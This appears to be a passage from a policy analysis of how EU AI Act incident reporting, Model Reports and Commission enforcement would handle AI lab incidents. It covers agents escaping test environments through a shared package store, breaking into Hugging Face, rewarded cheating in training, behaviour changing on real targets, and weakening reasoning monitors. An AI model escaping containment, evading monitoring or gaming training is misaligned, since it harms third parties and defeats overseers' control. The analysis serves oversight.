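### The Commission's position

The Commission rejects the claim that testing is exempt. In October, Regnier said it could enforce the law against any provider, "starting from the testing phase", after a loss of control that affected the EU's internal market. He included cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse, according to The New Indian Express. This would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in. But Article 3(49) mentions neither "loss of control" nor an effect on the internal market, so his statement leaves unclear which of the four harms an escaped model must cause. He was also describing enforcement of the Act in general, and the Commission's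 power to act against a provider does not oblige the provider to report.

Later that month, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the report, both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests to leading providers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

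The AI Office can request information about an event whether or not it was a serious incident, so it can ask about the wiki or RubyGems without first deciding whether either met that threshold. But it can only ask about events it has heard of, and it learned of RubyGems only after outsiders had found it. A provider could also argue that the exemption for testing limits these requests as much as it limits the duty to report.

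As of mid-October 2026, the Commission appears to have explained the reporting threshold for general-purpose models only in remarks to the press. Its draft guidance covers only the separate duty for high-risk systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) confirms. According to the European Commission, the Code's signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce to apply the Code coherently, and the AI Office chairs it. The AI Office could use the Taskforce to agree with signatories on whether a breach is reportable in itself and which incidents in testing count. Any agreement would not bind Meta or other companies that have not signed the Code.

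## Does the analysis lead to remedies?

When OpenAI rebuilt the package store that its agents had crashed in July 2026, it fixed the crash but not the reason the agents were misusing the store, and they soon reached the internet again. Under the Code, a Signatory also reports its response before it has to explain the cause. This order makes sense for stopping harm, but the provider needs to revisit its remedy once it understands what went wrong.

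### What points 6 and 7 require

Point 6 of Measure 9.2 covers "what, if anything, the Signatory intends to do or has done in response", and point 7 covers what, if anything, the Signatory recommends that the AI Office and national authorities do. Both belong in the initial report, due within two to 15 days. The words "if anything" allow a Signatory to report that it will do nothing. That may be reasonable if, for example, the shop in the limescale case has already shut down its chatbot.

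The final report covers all nine points, so it includes both the cause and the remedy, but the Signatory does not have to say which measure addresses which cause. For example, the chatbot's provider could write under point 6 that it had added a filter, and under point 8 that the shop's instruction had made the dangerous advice six times as common. The AI Office would have to compare the two entries to notice that nobody had dealt with the instruction.

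The Signatory also does not have to show that a measure works. According to the European Commission's text of the Code, Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing the effectiveness of their systemic risk mitigations, and they describe the limitations of their safety mitigations in the Model Report. The nine points contain nothing similar, so the provider could report its new filter without mentioning that the advice still got through in 1.5% of replays.

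The Code sets no deadline for carrying out what the Signatory "intends to do". The final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, and an incident is resolved only if the Signatory has "adopted" corrective measures. "Adopted" could mean that the measures are in operation or only that management has approved them. On the second reading, a provider could approve a retraining programme in April, file its final report in June and never finish the retraining. No incident report would reveal this, because none follows the final report.

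The Code links causes to remedies more closely in Measure 1.3, on the Framework. When a Signatory assesses why it did not follow its Framework, it also makes "remediation plans" if the failure could happen again. This would suit a case in which staff ignored an alert. But the Code sets no deadline for these plans either.

Point 7 could help other companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI could have recommended that the AI Office warn other developers to check whether shared services in their test environments connect to the internet. Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information but still allows the authorities to issue warnings. However, the AI Office does not have to act on or reply to a recommendation, and a provider is unlikely to recommend a closer inspection of itself.

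### How an incident can change a Model Report

A Model Report contains the justification for accepting a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, signatories update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". Such grounds include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one.

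Suppose a provider tests an agent in 30,000 separate runs, and it never leaves its test environment. The provider can then be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below about one in 10,000 runs. Its Framework sets a maximum rate of one in 1,000, among other criteria, so the provider claims a tenfold safety margin in its Model Report.

Some of the agents then escape and break into another company's systems. In its root cause analysis, the provider finds that the agents could exchange messages through a shared service. In a new test where agents can communicate, 12 of 400 runs end in an escape, or 3% (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7% to 5.2%). Even the low end of that range is 17 times the accepted rate. The original calculation was correct, but it applied only to agents working alone.

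The finding should change the Model Report as follows:

| Part of the Model Report | Before the incident | After the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated escape rate | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 3 in 100 when agents can communicate |
| Safety margin | Tenfold | None |
| Conditions under which the justification fails | New tools; more computing power | Also any channel between agents |
| Mitigations | A sealed environment | A sealed environment for each agent, with no shared services |
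| Decision | Proceed | Restrict the model until new tests support the claim |

The last row follows from Measure 4.2, under which Signatories proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they restrict or withdraw it as necessary, add mitigations and assess the risks again. The provider would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to show that the repaired set-up meets the limit of one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to restore its old margin. Restricting the model is probably the strongest remedy in the Code, and it applies to a model's development as well as its sale.

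If the provider had instead concluded that an engineer had left a network connection open, it could have closed the connection and kept its estimate of one in 10,000. It might then have decided that the incident had not materially undermined the justification. The depth of the root cause analysis can therefore determine whether the Model Report changes, and the provider decides both.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes a broader version of this criticism. The Code requires providers to justify their criteria for accepting risk, but leaves them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which providers make such judgements, so that it can compare their choices. Deciding what counts as "materially undermined" would be a good candidate for inclusion.

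The Code offers some protection against a provider that dismisses an incident too easily. For its most capable models on the market, a Signatory sends the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, after a new risk assessment that takes serious incidents and near misses into account. But it may skip the update if the model has not changed since the last update. Otherwise, after an incident, it should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it. The updated report includes a changelog explaining what changed and why.

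An unreleased model has no Model Report to update, because Signatories create the report before placing a model on the market. The research model that made up 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack may have had no report for this reason. The attack could still be a reason to update the reports on similar models, including models from OpenAI's competitors.

The limescale accident might not affect a Model Report, because a household accident may have no bearing on systemic risk. In that case, the AI Office would learn of the remedy only from the incident reports.

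### Remedies for devices and aircraft

Under the EU medical-device regulation, a manufacturer that changes or recalls a product to prevent serious incidents must report this "field safety corrective action" to the authorities before starting it, except in urgent cases. It must also send users a notice that explains the malfunction and the risk and tells them what to do. The national authority assesses whether the action is adequate and whether others are necessary. In the infusion pump case, the authority could tell the manufacturer that its software update was not enough and that hospitals should stop using the pump until they had installed it.

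In aviation, the recipient of a safety recommendation must reply within 90 days and, where appropriate, say how long the action will take. The investigation authority then has 60 days to say whether it considers the reply adequate. It cannot force the recipient to act, but it keeps a record of the replies.

| Question | Code | Medical devices | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the remedy? | The provider | The manufacturer | The investigator |
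| When must someone describe it? | In the initial report | Before it begins, except in urgent cases | Within 90 days of the recommendation |
| Is a timetable necessary? | No | Yes, on the report form | Where appropriate |
| Must an authority judge whether it is adequate? | No | Yes | Yes, within 60 days of the reply |
| Must the company tell affected users? | Not under the incident commitments | Yes | No general duty |

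Neither system guarantees that a remedy reaches everyone who needs it. *FDA Should Enhance Its Oversight of Recalls*, a 2011 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that in many of the highest-risk device recalls, manufacturers could not correct or remove every device, partly because they could not find them all. The FDA also lacked clear criteria for judging whether a company had done enough.

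The US investigation authority, the NTSB, has long reported that recipients act favourably on roughly four in five of its recommendations. This figure is the NTSB's own assessment and covers all transport, not just aviation. Acting on a recommendation can take years. For example, the BEA made its recommendation on stall training in 2011, but EASA's requirements for airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls took effect only in 2016.

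A provider that runs its model on its own servers has an advantage over a device manufacturer because it can change the model for every user at once. If people can download the model, however, the provider is worse off than the manufacturer, because it may not know who has a copy and cannot make anyone install a new version.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI removed the package store from the test environment, which directly addresses how its agents reached the internet. Testing this remedy would require checking for other shared services, because an agent that finds one route closed may look for another. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model. This would reduce the danger whatever caused the incident, so it does not show whether the company had found the right cause.

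On 16 September, OpenAI announced its internal framework for reporting incidents faster, according to Euractiv. A week earlier, Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reported that the company was working on standards for when and how to disclose such incidents, which it intended the rest of the industry to be able to use too.

The framework most closely matches OpenAI's explanation that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' message board. But slow reporting was only part of the problem, since staff had let the run continue after the June alert. Faster reports would help only if the people who received them were more willing to stop a test. Sending staff a realistic but invented alert and seeing what they do would be a better check of this remedy.

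Fixes to flawed training are the hardest to verify. A provider can correct training tasks that reward cheating, but to learn whether the correction worked, it would have to train a model on the new tasks and give that model the same opportunity to misbehave in an environment that was actually secure. The Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes in "alignment and control" techniques, but gave no details.

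Future analyses may also have weaker evidence. Both published investigations of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship model, reports that monitoring the model's reasoning has become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

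Anthropic first responded by reviewing 141,006 past test runs. This search for incidents was valuable, but it does not prevent another test environment from being misconfigured. The remedy for that cause would be to check before each test that the model cannot reach the internet.

In September, Anthropic also committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. They might help explain why its models behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real, which a misconfiguration does not account for. However, the commitment is voluntary and could change quickly. Martino Lena points out that only days earlier, the company had withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK's AI Security Institute before release.

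| Stated cause | Measure | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a shared package store led to the internet | Removed the store from the test environment | Well, if there is no other route |
| OpenAI: leaders did not recognise the warning signs | Framework for faster reporting | Partly; staff had already had an early alert |
| Anthropic: misconfigured test environments | Reviewed past runs | Finds old cases but does not prevent new ones |
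| Anthropic: behaviour after signs of a real target, still under analysis | Outside evaluators inside the company | May help find the cause |

### What the AI Office can do with a weak report

If the chatbot's provider reports that its filter failed, gives no evidence, and promises a better one, the AI Office's first option is to request information under Article 91. It could ask for the conversation log, the results of any replays and the date the new filter began to work. According to The Next Web, Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, said that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

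If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so after an alert from the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. An alert needs only a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

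The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the access the Commission can demand, including the source code, the model weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would let the provider follow the evaluation. With this access, the AI Office could repeat the provider's replays, or run ones the provider had left out, as long as the provider still had the version of the model involved.

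The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it considers any contract they had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it could make it harder to appoint the few researchers who have already investigated these incidents at a company's invitation.

Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures, but it is less straightforward than it looks. As adopted in 2024, it gives three options:

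- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and authorised representatives;
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The first option does not include Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. The Commission would therefore normally have to evaluate the model before it could request a specific fix after a weak incident report. An evaluation of the chatbot might never raise concern about a *systemic* risk, even if the filter was still bad.

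A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding, which turns what a company "intends to do" into an obligation. Under the implementing act, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks these commitments or gave misleading information, or if the measures the Commission requested prove ineffective. These rules come closest to the missing test of whether a remedy worked, but they apply only once the Commission has opened proceedings.

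In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, on the basis of a preliminary finding. For example, it can stop a company from offering its model on the market.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A provider would not automatically face a fine for failing to carry out a remedy described in its incident report, because the report does not make the remedy binding. It would more easily face a fine for lying about the remedy in reply to a formal request.

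Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider under Article 89, according to Mondaq. The shop could do this if it thought the provider had unfairly blamed its instructions, but it would first have to find out what the provider had written.

### The first requests

Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. According to Virkkunen's account in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 others received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations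 should work. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Its members then contributed questions to further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked both companies about all cases in which models had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and any resulting changes to their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

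The last question asks the companies to connect each change to an incident, which makes up for some of what point 6 omits. By asking about all cases, the AI Office may also learn of events that a company did not consider serious enough to report. The Commission's summary does not mention asking whether the changes worked, an obvious next question.

As of mid-October, the Commission had not found an infringement or imposed a sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In late November, the AI Office was looking for experts to advise it on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop. Martino Lena writes that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams could check whether a company had carried out a remedy without waiting for its next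 report.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to follow up every promise. In June, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100.

### Who can read the reports

Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Code gives the public no right to read them. Its commitment to publish summaries covers Frameworks and Model Reports but not incident reports.

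Some outsiders may see part of the information:

| Reader | What they may see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Information it needs for its work | Members sign a confidentiality declaration |
| Experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model | Information relevant to the evaluation | Confidentiality and security rules |
| A company facing a possible fine | Documents that the Commission cites against it | Redactions to protect other companies' secrets |
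| That company's outside lawyers and technical experts | In principle, the Commission's unredacted file | Terms that forbid them to share it with the company |

The last two rows concern proceedings that may end in a fine, and the rules also cover documents from other companies. If Hugging Face gave the Commission its own account of the attack, OpenAI's outside lawyers might be able to read it during proceedings against OpenAI. Hugging Face would have no such right to read OpenAI's incident report, although it would probably benefit from the root cause analysis more than anyone else outside the AI Office.

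The Commission can publish information from its file if it contains no confidential material or if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object. It could release a root cause analysis this way, with the sensitive parts removed, but the power applies only to proceedings, not to every incident report.

Other providers therefore depend on what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic found three incidents of its own after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office, Anthropic would have depended on the Office to pass on a warning.
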